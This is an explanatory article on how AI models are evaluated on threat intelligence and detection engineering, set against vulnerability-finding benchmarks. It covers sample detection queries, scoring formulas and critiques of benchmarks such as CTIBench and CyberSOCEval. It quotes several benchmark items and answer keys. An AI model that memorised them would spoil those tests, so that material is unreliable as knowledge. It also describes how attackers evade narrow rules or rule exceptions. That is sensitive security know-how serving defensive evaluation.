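# How AI models are tested on threat intelligence and detection engineering, compared with vulnerability finding

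## What defenders do, what flaw finders do, and how each is scored

Cybersecurity benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI models on security work. The best-known ones test attack by asking the model to find a flaw in a program or break into a network. Newer ones test defence by asking it to read reports about attackers, search an organisation's logs for traces of them, or write rules that will raise an alarm the next time. A correct answer looks quite different in the two kinds of work, so a score of 0.6 on one is hard to compare with 0.6 on the other.

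### From a threat report to a detection rule

Most large organisations run or hire a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems and investigates alerts. The team works from telemetry, the logs that computers, cloud services and identity systems record about what happens on them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioners' reports of large enterprises that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Nobody could read all of them, so the team depends on detection rules. A detection rule is a standing query that software runs against each new log record, raising an alert when the record matches. Writing and testing these rules is called detection engineering.

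Defenders decide what to write rules about using cyber threat intelligence (CTI), which is information about attackers, their tools and their methods. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its glossary entry for *threat intelligence* that someone must have analysed or enriched the information enough to support a decision. CTI usually comes as a written report.

An attacker who has broken into a Linux machine may want to keep access to it after a reboot or a password change, which defenders call persistence. One way is to schedule a task with `at`, a small Linux utility that runs a command once at a chosen time. *Linux Detection Engineering*, a guide from the security software company Elastic, shows how an attacker can use `at` to open a connection back to their own machine a minute later. Elastic notes that `at` is a second choice for persistence because most Linux distributions do not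 install it by default and each job runs only once. Using `at` also leaves traces, because the system logs the start of the program and `at` writes a job file to a known folder.

An analyst who reads this report first gives the behaviour a standard name. ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, sorts attacker behaviour into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve) and techniques (how). Scheduled tasks are technique T1053. MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), the entry for `at` (T1053.002), lists groups that have used the utility and the traces to look for on each operating system.

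Next comes the log source. Microsoft's endpoint security product keeps a table called DeviceProcessEvents, with a row for each program that starts: the time, the machine, the account and the full command line. To search it, the analyst writes in Kusto Query Language (KQL), the language that Microsoft's security products use for logs. A short query for this attack might read:

```
DeviceProcessEvents
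| where FileName == "at" or ProcessCommandLine contains "| at now"
| project Timestamp, DeviceName, AccountName, ProcessCommandLine
```

The first line picks the table. The second keeps the rows where `at` started or where someone passed it a command from the shell, and the third chooses the columns to show. The analyst looks at the returned rows, adjusts the conditions and runs the query again.

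Once the query works, the analyst can write the same logic as a Sigma rule. Sigma is a text format for detection rules that belongs to no vendor. A converter translates a Sigma rule into KQL or another product's language, and SigmaHQ, the project's public collection, holds more than 3,000 of them. A rule for the piped version of the attack could look like this:

```
title: Command piped to at
logsource:
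    product: linux
    category: process_creation
detection:
    selection:
        CommandLine|contains: '| at now'
    condition: selection
level: medium
```

This rule is so narrow that an attacker can evade it by putting the commands in a file and passing the file to `at`. The rule already in the public collection, *Scheduled Task/Job At* (Günal, 2020), is broader and matches every start of `at` or its background service. It would catch both versions of the attack, but also every administrator who uses `at` for ordinary maintenance. Günal lists that as a known source of false positives and rates the rule's severity as low. Most of detection engineering consists of choosing how broadly a rule should match, somewhere between these two.

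AI models can now go through the whole sequence. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for writing detection rules, includes one run on this attack. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the technique, found a relevant Elastic report and Günal's existing rule, sampled the process table, and refined its query until it covered three variants of the attack. It then submitted a KQL query and a Sigma rule.

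Threat hunting uses the same queries without waiting for an alert. The hunter suspects that an intruder may already be inside and searches the telemetry for signs of one. Elastic ran a broad hunt for scheduled-task persistence on its own test systems and got 76 hits. Some came from its attack-simulation tool, some from real malware that it had run there, and some were false positives. A hunter could review that many hits in an afternoon, but the same query running as a permanent rule on a large network could produce more alerts than the team can handle.

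### From a software flaw to a proof of concept

Flaw finders work on programs instead of logs. Suppose an image viewer reads a number from the start of a file, takes it as the length of the next field, and copies that many bytes into a space that holds 64. If the programmer forgot to check the number, a length of 500 will make the viewer overwrite whatever lies next to that space in memory. Someone can find this flaw by reading the source code or by fuzzing, which means feeding the program huge numbers of slightly altered files until one crashes it.

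The finder then shows that the flaw is real with a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers it. Here the PoC is an image file with a false length. Testers usually build the program with a sanitiser, a checking tool that stops the program at the first illegal memory access and prints where it happened. They can also run the same file on the repaired version. If the old version crashes and the repaired one does not, the file triggers the flaw that the repair removed. CyberGym, a large benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws, uses this kind of check. An exploit goes further than a PoC by using the flaw to do something an attacker wants, such as running commands on the victim's machine.

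A model looking for a flaw can check whether each attempt succeeded, because the program either crashes or keeps running. A model writing a detection rule gets back unlabeled rows of log data and has to identify which ones belong to the attack, as an analyst would.

### How the answers are scored

Every test needs ground truth, the answers or labels it scores the model against. For a PoC, a crash in the right version can serve as ground truth. For a detection rule, testers have to know which log records the attack produced, and the easiest way to find out is to carry out the attack themselves on a test system. The measures below turn the comparison with ground truth into a number.

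| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | tasks solved ÷ all tasks | 30 of 50 tasks solved: 0.60 |
| Reward | sum of (weight × score) over the parts of a task, with weights that add up to 1 | right log table (weight 0.4, score 1) and half-good rule (weight 0.6, score 0.5): 0.70 |
| Exact match | 1 if the answer equals the key, otherwise 0 | T1053.003 where the key has T1053.002: 0 |
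| Jaccard similarity | items in both lists ÷ items in either list | model names two techniques, key has only one of them: 0.50 |
| Precision | malicious items flagged ÷ all items flagged | 40 of 50: 0.80 |
| Recall | malicious items flagged ÷ all malicious items | 40 of 80: 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.80 ÷ 1.30: about 0.62 |

The last three examples describe one rule. It returns 50 events, of which 40 are malicious, and the logs contain 80 malicious events in all. Four out of five of its alerts are right, but it misses half of the malicious events. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a rule that flags everything scores poorly when malicious events are rare. In a log of 10,000 events with 80 malicious ones, such a rule has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.008. The ordinary average of those is about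 0.50, while F1 is about 0.016.

Reward and success rate are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1. A success rate of 0.60 means that the model solved 60% of the tasks, but a model could earn an average reward of 0.60 by doing part of every task and finishing none. For exact-match scoring, the designers must decide whether to accept T1053 when the answer key has T1053.002. A strict rule gives no credit for T1053, even though an analyst could reasonably choose that label.

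Some answers can't be checked against an answer key. Whether a Sigma rule is specific enough for production use is a matter of judgement, so test designers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output against written criteria. This is cheap and fairly consistent, but the judge can make errors, so Chakraborty and colleagues had security researchers review a sample of its grades.

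Every score, whatever its formula, also depends on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. When Chakraborty and colleagues took away the tools for reading threat reports, all five models they tested scored lower. A published score reflects both the model and the harness, so two laboratories using different harnesses can get different scores from the same model.

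The other is contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. Defensive tests are exposed to it because defenders share their work freely. Günal's rule for `at` has been public since 2020, and a model might reproduce it from memory without reading the logs. Tests that use known software flaws have the same problem, since fixes and PoCs for many of them are online. Log data from a new attack simulation is safer until someone publishes it.

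### Why false alarms decide whether a rule is usable

A rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events would raise 10,000 false alarms a day on a network with 10 million harmless events a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than a hundred eight-hour shifts.

The rule in the F1 example raised ten false alarms. If the test log held 10,000 harmless events, that is the same 0.1% rate. Its precision in the test was 0.80. On the larger network, with the same 80 malicious events, the same rule would still find 40 of them but would also raise 10,000 false alarms. Its precision would fall to about 0.004 and its F1 to about 0.008. A benchmark with little harmless activity in its logs can therefore make a rule look far better than it would be in use.

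Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the general case in 2000. Let *b* be the share of events that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless events that the detector wrongly flags. Then:

precision = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each, so that *b* is 0.00002. Even with perfect recall, *f* must fall to one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 0.7 at that *f* only reduces the share of real alarms to 58%. When malicious events are this rare, precision depends mostly on *f*. Axelsson put the daily limit at 100 false alarms. At that limit, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care when one went off.

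Measurements since then fit the argument. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) recorded one detection tool in a real company for a week, which included an attack staged by the researchers. Just six of the tool's rules raised 15,060 alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% came from true attacks. In 49% of the alerts, the rule had correctly matched the activity it was written for, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Better pattern-matching would not have removed those alerts, because recognising the activity as legitimate required knowledge of the business. Analysts who face such queues start to miss real attacks, an effect known as alert fatigue.

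The usual remedy is to add an exception to the noisy rule, but attackers can exploit some exceptions to avoid detection. Dhananjeyan and U examined nine years of changes to the public Sigma collection and found that maintainers had added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exceptions based on a file path just by choosing a suitable file name. If the `at` rule ignores a script called `backup.sh`, for example, the attacker can give the malicious script that name.

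Flaw finders also raise false alarms when they report flaws that do not exist. But most of these reports can be checked automatically, within seconds, by testing whether the PoC works. Defenders have no test for alerts that is as fast and automatic.

### Who uses the scores

Buyers use these tests to choose a model. In announcing *CTI-REALM*, Microsoft presents the benchmark as a way for heads of security engineering to compare models before relying on one, but still advises human review before any rule goes live. Of the models they tested, Chakraborty and colleagues recommend Claude Opus for quality and GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting for value. Buyers need to know whether such results would hold on their own logs, with their own volume of harmless events.

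AI laboratories report the scores when they announce models, and use them during development to find a model's weaknesses before customers do. For announcements, the laboratories generally choose which tests to report and which harness to run, and they have an interest in high scores.

Evaluators who judge risk, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, look mainly at the attack scores because they want to know how much a model would help someone break into a system. Their worst error is to judge a dangerous model harmless because a clumsy harness understated what it can do, while buyers lose out when a test overstates a model's abilities.

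## Threat intelligence as exam questions: CTIBench, AthenaBench and CyberSOCEval

The simplest way to test a model on threat intelligence is to give it an exam. The model answers each question once, sometimes using an attached report or log, and a program compares the answer with a key. CTIBench, AthenaBench and CyberSOCEval all work this way. They are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and researchers still use them. *MiST* (2026), a paper on training models for security work, reports scores on both CTIBench and AthenaBench. But an exam leaves out much of what an analyst does, and small choices in the scoring code can affect a result more than switching models does.

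### The five tasks of CTIBench

Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024), in *CTIBench*, assembled 4,610 questions from public sources and divided them into five tasks.

More than half of the questions (2,500) are multiple choice with four options. Most come from ATT&CK and from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause software flaws. GPT-4o drafted the questions from the catalogue pages. People then checked about 3,000 of them, corrected wrong answers, and threw out questions that had no clear answer or more than one. The score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. One item asks how the ransomware Clop avoids detection in a sandbox, an isolated machine on which analysts run malware to watch what it does. The answer key gives "Using the sleep command", and all five models in the 2024 test got it wrong. One of the wrong options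 is calling NtDelayExecution, the function Windows itself uses to make a program sleep. A model that chose this option would have been wrong about little more than the catalogue's wording, which an analyst who needed it would look up.

Another 1,000 questions test weakness mapping. The model reads the description of a known flaw and must pick its CWE class from more than 900. The descriptions and official classes come from 2024 entries in NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and only an exact match with the official class counts. One description reports a "use-after-free" in the Linux kernel, which means that a program keeps using memory it has already released. This item is easy because the right answer, CWE-416, is named "Use After Free". Others require more judgement because a long description can fit several classes.

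For severity prediction, the model reads 1,000 descriptions from the same database and rates each flaw under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). This is a public formula that turns eight ratings, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether they could read data, into a number from 0 to 10. The model supplies the ratings and a program does the arithmetic. The score is the mean absolute deviation (MAD) from the official number:

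MAD = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ |predicted score − official score|

A lower error is better. Under the official ratings for the same kernel flaw, an attacker with an ordinary local account could make the system unavailable but could not read or change data, which gives a score of 5.5. A model that assumes the attacker could also read and change everything produces a score of 7.8, an error of 2.3. A model that assumes the attacker could read everything but not disrupt the system also produces 5.5, so its error is zero even though two of its eight ratings are wrong.

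The technique extraction task is much smaller, with 60 malware descriptions from ATT&CK, half of them from 2024. The model lists the ATT&CK techniques in each, leaving out sub-techniques, and the prompt includes the full list of technique numbers. One description covers adbupd, a backdoor that can run a copy of the Windows command prompt, encrypt its traffic, and use a script to survive a reboot. The correct answer is T1059, T1573 and T1546. A model that answers T1059, T1573 and T1053 has a precision and a recall of two-thirds each, so its F1 is also two-thirds. The text of Alam and colleagues' paper describes the overall score as micro-F1, which pools all the answers before computing one score, but the results table labels it macro-F1, which averages separate scores.

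The last task is attribution. The model gets one of 50 reports by security companies, with the names of the attackers and their malware blanked out, and has to name the group responsible. Groups often have several names, so the scoring program searches a network of known aliases. For one report, the correct answer was CHRYSENE, and the program accepted GPT-4's answer, OilRig, because it is another name for the same group. For another, the correct answer was MuddyWater and GPT-4's answer was APT35. Both groups are Iranian and MITRE lists them as related, so this counted as "plausible". The search for related groups has no limit on the number of steps, so an answer linked to the correct group only by a long chain of loose connections can also count as plausible.

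### CTIBench scores in 2024 and 2026

Alam and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, but those scores are now out of date. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues ran ten newer models on CTIBench in April and May 2026 (*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, 2026). The table shows results for two of these models under the original scoring rules.

| Task | Measure | Best of five models, 2024 | GPT-5.4, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 |
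|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | accuracy | 71.0% | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Weakness mapping | accuracy | 72.0% | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| Severity | MAD, lower is better | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Techniques | F1 | 0.64 | not reported | not reported |
| Attribution | correct | 52% | 74% | 86% |
| Attribution | correct or plausible | 86% | 86% | 94% |

For technique extraction, Berriche and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong, with no partial credit. GPT-5.4 got three of the 60 descriptions right (5.0%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got five (8.3%). A model can find most of the techniques in every description and still score close to zero, so these figures do not mean that models have got worse since 2024.

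Scores on weakness mapping have hardly changed in two years. RedSage-Qwen3, a small model trained on security text, scored 78.0% and beat both large models. Security companies also use such scores to advertise specialist models. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives 75.3% for a model with 8 billion parameters. If models this small can match the largest, the task probably depends more on knowing how the NVD labels flaws than on general reasoning ability. Some of the remaining errors may also involve flaws that fit two classes.

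Attribution improved the most, but the reports were already public in 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training with the names left in. Alam and colleagues found signs of this at the time. GPT-4 named the right group in 58% of reports from before its training cutoff and 42% of later ones, although with only 50 reports the difference could be chance. They found less evidence of it in weakness mapping, where four of the five models did slightly worse on flaws from 2021 than on flaws from 2024 that they could not have seen.

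### What AthenaBench changed

Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) built *AthenaBench* to fix several of these problems. Two of them work at Athena Security Group, a security company. The test has 8,100 questions. A program fetches recent entries from the NVD and ATT&CK, so anyone can build a new set of questions from a chosen range of dates. The published set uses flaws from January to July 2025 and techniques that MITRE added or changed between January 2024 and July 2025.

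Fresh questions protect against contamination only if someone keeps making them. Berriche and colleagues were still using the 8,100 questions in spring 2026, after the full set had become public. But a new set would make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

For the two tasks on software flaws, Alam and colleagues removed duplicate and very short descriptions. For weakness mapping, they kept only flaws with a single official class. Multiple-choice questions now have five options, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 25% to 20%. GPT-5 wrote the questions, then GPT-5 and Gemini tried to answer them. People reviewed every question that either model got wrong and removed 279 that were ambiguous or lacked context. They did not have to review questions that both models got right, so an error in the answer key could have remained if both models made the same mistake.

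Technique extraction changed more. Each question now describes a single technique in a short attack story that GPT-5 wrote from the ATT&CK entry. In one, an attacker stops the security software on a Windows server and changes its settings so that it will not resume scanning. The answer is T1562, the technique for disabling defences. Each question has one right answer, so the score is plain accuracy. This makes the results easier to read, but the model no longer has to separate several techniques in one text.

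The attribution task uses 100 profiles instead of 50 reports. GPT-5 wrote each profile by turning a report into a list of facts about the attackers, and human reviewers checked for clues that gave away the group's name. A sample profile describes a group that controls its malware through Google Sheets and Google Drive, and the answer is APT41. Unlike the reports in CTIBench, this profile keeps the names of the malware, so an analyst could probably identify the group within a minute by searching for one of them online.

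The new task is mitigation. The model reads an attack story and lists, by number, the countermeasures that MITRE recommends. In one story, which uses the `at` command again but on Windows, an attacker with administrator rights schedules a program to run at 03:00 under the most powerful system account. The answer key lists M1018 (managing user accounts), M1026 (managing privileged accounts), M1028 (configuring the operating system) and M1047 (auditing). Answers are scored by F1, so a model that gave two of these and one other measure would have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 of 0.57. It would lose marks for the extra measure even if a defender would find it useful, because the key contains only what MITRE has linked to the technique.

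Alam and colleagues also turned the severity error into a percentage, so that they could average all six tasks:

severity score = 1 − MAD ÷ 7.7

The percentages make severity prediction look closer to solved than it is. The official scores in the data ran from 2.3 to 10, a range of 7.7. A model that always answered 6.15, the middle of the range, would never be off by more than 3.85 points and would score at least 50%. GPT-5's 85.4% corresponds to an average error of about 1.1 points, roughly the same as Gemini 1.5's on CTIBench's older flaws.

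All twelve models' results are below, in percent. The combined score is the plain average of the six tasks.

| Model | Multiple choice | Techniques | Weakness mapping | Mitigation (F1) | Severity | Attribution | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.0 | 76.0 | 71.6 | 32.6 | 85.4 | 39.0 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 76.2 | 71.2 | 28.4 | 85.4 | 31.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 51.6 | 71.3 | 20.2 | 84.7 | 35.0 | 58.0 |
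| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.1 | 51.6 | 65.1 | 13.4 | 78.5 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4 | 78.7 | 35.8 | 63.1 | 15.1 | 84.7 | 31.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 30.4 | 60.0 | 11.1 | 70.1 | 26.0 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.9 | 31.6 | 56.7 | 11.1 | 63.8 | 22.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama-Primus-Merged | 76.3 | 33.8 | 56.6 | 6.6 | 71.9 | 17.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.6 | 19.4 | 54.1 | 7.0 | 80.3 | 17.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 5.5 | 82.6 | 16.0 | 40.1 |
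| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 16.4 | 42.8 | 3.6 | 74.0 | 24.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.7 | 5.6 | 45.4 | 4.8 | 79.6 | 15.0 | 37.5 |

Every model, even the smallest, scored above 70% on the multiple-choice questions. Scores varied far more on technique extraction, from 5.6% to 76.2%. Mitigation and attribution were hard for all of them.

Alam and colleagues interpret the low scores on mitigation and attribution as a sign of weak reasoning, but their experiment with web search suggests that failure to recall facts was at least part of the problem. When GPT-5 could search the web, its mitigation score rose from 32.6% to 51.9% and its attribution score from 39% to 63%. Technique extraction gained only 3.6 points. In one test scenario, an attacker plugs in a small device that lets them control a computer's keyboard and mouse remotely. Without search, GPT-5 recommended dividing up the network so that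 nobody could reach the device, which is sensible advice but earned no credit. With search, it found the ATT&CK page and earned credit for giving MITRE's answer, which is to restrict what hardware people may install.

*CTIConnect* (2025), a benchmark for models that can look up threat intelligence, criticises CTIBench for making models answer from memory alone. The criticism is fair, because analysts don't work from memory. But the questions come from public pages, so a model that can search may find the page the answer key came from.

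Newer models have done better on some of the hard tasks without search. In the tests by Berriche and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.1% on mitigation, 82.2% on techniques and 47% on attribution under the original rules. GPT-5.4 scored 40.7%, 68.6% and 33%. Two of these figures are lower than the older GPT-5's, possibly because the two research groups used different settings for how long the model could reason.

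Comparing attribution scores across the two tests also helps to explain why those on CTIBench are high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right group in 86% of CTIBench's reports but only 47% of AthenaBench's profiles. When Berriche and colleagues graded both tests by the same rule, accepting true aliases and giving no credit for related groups, the scores were 82% and 42%, so the grading rule doesn't explain the gap. Either the model has memorized the older reports or the newer profiles contain less evidence to work from, but these scores don't show which.

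### CyberSOCEval: malware logs and whole reports

CTIBench and AthenaBench mostly use short texts that someone has already summarised. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the longer documents that analysts read. Its authors work at Meta and at CrowdStrike, which sells security software.

The malware part has 609 multiple-choice questions. The team ran real Windows malware in CrowdStrike's sandbox, which recorded what the malware did, including the programs it started, the files it created and the computers it contacted. The samples included ransomware, tools that steal passwords, tools that give an attacker remote control, and two kinds of malware that disable or evade security software. For each question, the model receives the sandbox's report, which can exceed 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The threat intelligence part has 588 questions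 on 45 reports from CrowdStrike and US government agencies. In the main test, the model receives these reports as page images.

A question can have several right answers, and the model doesn't know how many. Suppose a question lists four things that a piece of malware may have done:

- A: injected code into another program
- B: encrypted the user's files
- C: set itself to start with Windows
- D: sent data to a remote server

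If the log supports options A and C and the model answers A, C and D, it gets 0 under exact match, the main score. Under Jaccard similarity it gets 2/3, because two options are in both lists and three are in at least one. A model that answered only B would get 0 on both. Exact match therefore gives the same score to an answer with one mistake and one that is entirely wrong, which is why Deason and colleagues also report Jaccard similarity. Under Jaccard, answering only A gives 1/2, so leaving out a right option lowers the score more here than adding a wrong one. That may suit a team that worries more about missed attacks than false alarms, but another team might prefer the reverse.

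In the first version of the results, from September 2025, the models scored between 15% and 28% on malware. Microsoft's researchers then found a bug in the benchmark's code, which Deason and colleagues fixed in October. The corrected range is about 23–34%, although the overview at the start of their paper still gives the old range. On threat reports, the models scored 43–53%. They did 5 to 10 points better when they received the reports as text instead of images.

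These scores look low, but guessing would do far worse. Deason and colleagues calculate how often a guesser would succeed on a malware question with nine options. If the guesser first picks a number from one to nine at random, and then that many options, the chance of matching a key with *K* right answers is:

P(exact match) = (1 ÷ 9) × 1 ÷ C(9, *K*)

C(9, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* options from nine. For two right answers it is 36, so the chance is about 0.3%. Averaged over all the questions, the guesser scores 0.63%. The same method gives about 1.7% on the threat reports. A guesser could do better on the malware questions by always choosing one option, which would score 4.3% because about 39% of them have only one right answer. Always choosing two on the threat reports would score 2.9%. The models score well above these figures as well, so they are getting information from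 the documents.

Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained much less here than they do in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the models' makers had not trained them to reason about security, but they did not test this. They also left each model's thinking level at its default, so they did not measure how more thinking would affect the same model. *CT0* (2026) offers some evidence that more thinking can help. On 478 of the malware questions, an unmodified Qwen model answered 97 correctly, or 20.3%. Of several changes to how a model worked through the report, only a limited amount of thinking beat a short structured answer, and it needed two calls to the model instead of one.

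When Deason and colleagues cut the sandbox reports down to the most important fields, no model's score changed by a statistically significant amount. The volume of irrelevant data is therefore probably not what makes these questions hard.

### The SentinelLABS critique

*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from SentinelOne's research arm SentinelLABS, reviews CTIBench, CyberSOCEval and two other benchmarks and concludes that none of them measures what matters to defenders. SentinelOne sells security products and competes with CrowdStrike, so it has a commercial interest in how buyers see these tests. However, readers can check its arguments against the published papers they rest on.

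Its main objection is that exams don't reproduce an analyst's workflow. An exam supplies the question and the evidence, but a working analyst has to decide which alert to look at, which logs to fetch and when to hand the case to someone else. The analyst may also have to revise an early theory when new evidence arrives. None of the tests measures how quickly a team finds or contains an attack.

This is correct, and Deason and colleagues concede much of it. They chose multiple choice because it gives repeatable, interpretable results, and they warn against reading a score as a forecast of accuracy in a real SOC. They argue only that the scores can show which of two models is better. But SentinelLABS overstates its case when it calls CTIBench "yet another MCQ", meaning a multiple-choice test, because only one of its five tasks is multiple choice. In the other four, the model writes its own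 answer, although it still answers a fixed question once.

SentinelLABS also objects to the use of language models in the tests. Its summary incorrectly says that all of today's benchmarks "use LLMs to evaluate other LLMs". The body of the article correctly says only that all four use a model to write questions or grade answers. Llama models drafted most of the questions in CyberSOCEval, and security experts checked and edited every one, but an ordinary program scores the answers. CTIBench's scoring rules don't need an LLM judge either.

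Using a model to write the questions could still give that model or its relatives an advantage. Deason and colleagues say this may have helped the Llama models, and Alam and colleagues say it may have helped GPT-5 in AthenaBench. The AthenaBench results suggest that the advantage is small. GPT-5 wrote the attack stories for technique extraction, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later beat GPT-5 on all four tasks for which GPT-5 had written the material.

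The third complaint, about uneven statistics, holds for some of the tests. CyberSOCEval gives confidence intervals and calculates how large a difference between models the test could detect, and SentinelLABS credits it for this. CTIBench's results table has no intervals, and for attribution they would be wide. With 50 reports, the 95% interval around a score of 52% runs from about 38% to 66%, and Gemini 1.5's score of 38% is at the edge of that range. AthenaBench's 100 profiles are better, but GPT-5's four-point lead over GPT-4o there is a difference of four profiles.

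### How much depends on the scoring code

Errors in the benchmarks themselves may be a larger problem than any of these, though SentinelLABS says less about them. Correcting the bug in CyberSOCEval raised the lowest malware score by eight points and the highest by six, while only 11 to 13 points separated the best and worst models. Berriche and colleagues looked for such errors in eight security benchmarks, including CTIBench and AthenaBench, and found many.

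The most striking case is in CTIBench's weakness mapping task, where the original scoring code ignores any answer it cannot read. The code could read only two of the 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma 4. Both were right, so the model scored 100%, but counting all 1,000 questions would give 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues corrected the prompts and the code that reads the answers, Gemma 4 scored 70.9%, which is probably close to its real ability on this task.

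AthenaBench's severity task also excludes unreadable answers from scoring. Counting them as the largest possible error lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 56 percentage points. Attribution scores depend on what counts as correct. The same Llama 3.3 answers on CTIBench scored 44% when only the right group counted and 70% when related groups also did, while the model scored 0% on AthenaBench.

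These differences affect how the models rank. Berriche and colleagues compared the two tests' rankings of the ten models using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.24 for attribution and 0.29 for severity, so a buyer could reach quite different conclusions from two tests of the same skill. When the researchers applied one consistent set of rules, Gemma 4 rose three places on CTIBench and seven on AthenaBench, while the open model GPT-OSS fell five on each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept their places on both, so the top of these rankings is more reliable than the middle.

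The answer keys contain errors too. From the eight benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues picked out 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker searched authoritative sources for 998 of them and found that 238 had wrong keys. The error rate across all questions is probably much lower, since these were the suspicious ones.

Their own method relies on a language model to read and grade the answers, a weakness SentinelLABS would recognise. A second model agreed with 99.6% of the grades. On questions with short, definite answers, an LLM judge seems to introduce less error than the simple text-matching it replaces.

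### Whether exam scores predict analysts' work

A test with many tasks may still measure few skills. Berriche and colleagues found that a single underlying factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across the 23 tasks in the eight benchmarks. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on all of them. The ten models differed greatly in size and age, which makes such a factor easier to find, but the result still gives little support to claims that a model is especially good at one skill, such as attribution.

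Real reports may also be much harder than the texts in the exams. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) had people label 2,076 sentences from 83 complex reports. Some sentences described several techniques and 795 described none. The best of the open models they tested reached an F1 of 0.22. The open Llama 3 70B had scored 0.47 on CTIBench's malware summaries in 2024. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a lower score on real reports makes sense, because ATT&CK's summaries consist almost entirely of techniques, while a real report spreads them among background, quotations and guesses about motive. Ryan and colleagues argue that tests with simplified sentences have inflated earlier results.

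*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) follows an analyst's job more closely. The model decides which articles deserve attention, searches linked sources for more detail, and drafts a report on who carried out the attack and how. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, takes the results as evidence that scores on structured tests do not carry over to open-ended work. It also points out that the tasks come from a single organisation and that the experts' grading criteria are only partly public, so other researchers cannot fully repeat the test. The results are thin evidence for a general rule, though nobody has shown the opposite.

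SentinelLABS reviewed four benchmarks and thought ExCyTIn-Bench came closest to real work, because the model has to query the logs itself and can earn credit for steps along the way. It objected that the model still starts with a question someone else has written.

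## Searching logs for an attack: ExCyTIn-Bench and the Cyber Defense Benchmark

ExCyTIn-Bench, which comes mainly from Microsoft, gives the model a database of logs and a question about an attack recorded there. The Cyber Defense Benchmark, from the security company Simbian, gives it only a database of logs, so the model must find the attack and mark the events that belong to it. Models score far higher on ExCyTIn-Bench, but having a question to work from is only one of several possible reasons.

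### Eight attacks on an invented company

Microsoft uses a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, to demonstrate its security products. The company's tenant (a customer's separate area) on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has users, email and monitoring set up much like a real customer's. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) staged eight attacks in this tenant and collected the logs.

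The logs fill 57 tables, including records of sign-ins and emails, and DeviceProcessEvents, the table from the `at` example. Each attack copies a real one. The first follows a 2021 ransomware campaign by a group known as Manatee Tempest, and another copies a 2024 fraud in which the attacker took over an email account. The shortest attack lasted 11 minutes and the longest more than five days. Each attack's database holds about 365,000 rows on average, or about 115,000 excluding the largest database.

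Microsoft's security products ran during the attacks and raised between 157 and 2,770 alerts per attack. The database includes these alerts alongside the raw logs.

### How a graph of the attack produces questions

Wu and colleagues first considered having a language model read a whole incident and write questions about it. The questions were generic, and some had no definite answer, so the researchers decided to build questions from a graph instead.

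Every alert lists its entities, which is Wu and colleagues' term for the things involved in it, such as accounts, files and IP addresses (the numeric addresses of machines on a network). On the graph, a line joins each alert to each of its entities, so two alerts that mention the same account are linked through it. An analyst follows the same links when moving from one alert to the next.

To make a question, a program picks a start alert and a target alert. It takes the two entities in the start alert that are farthest from the target as background, and the entity in the target alert that is farthest from the start as the answer. A language model then writes the question and lists the steps of the shortest route as a reference solution.

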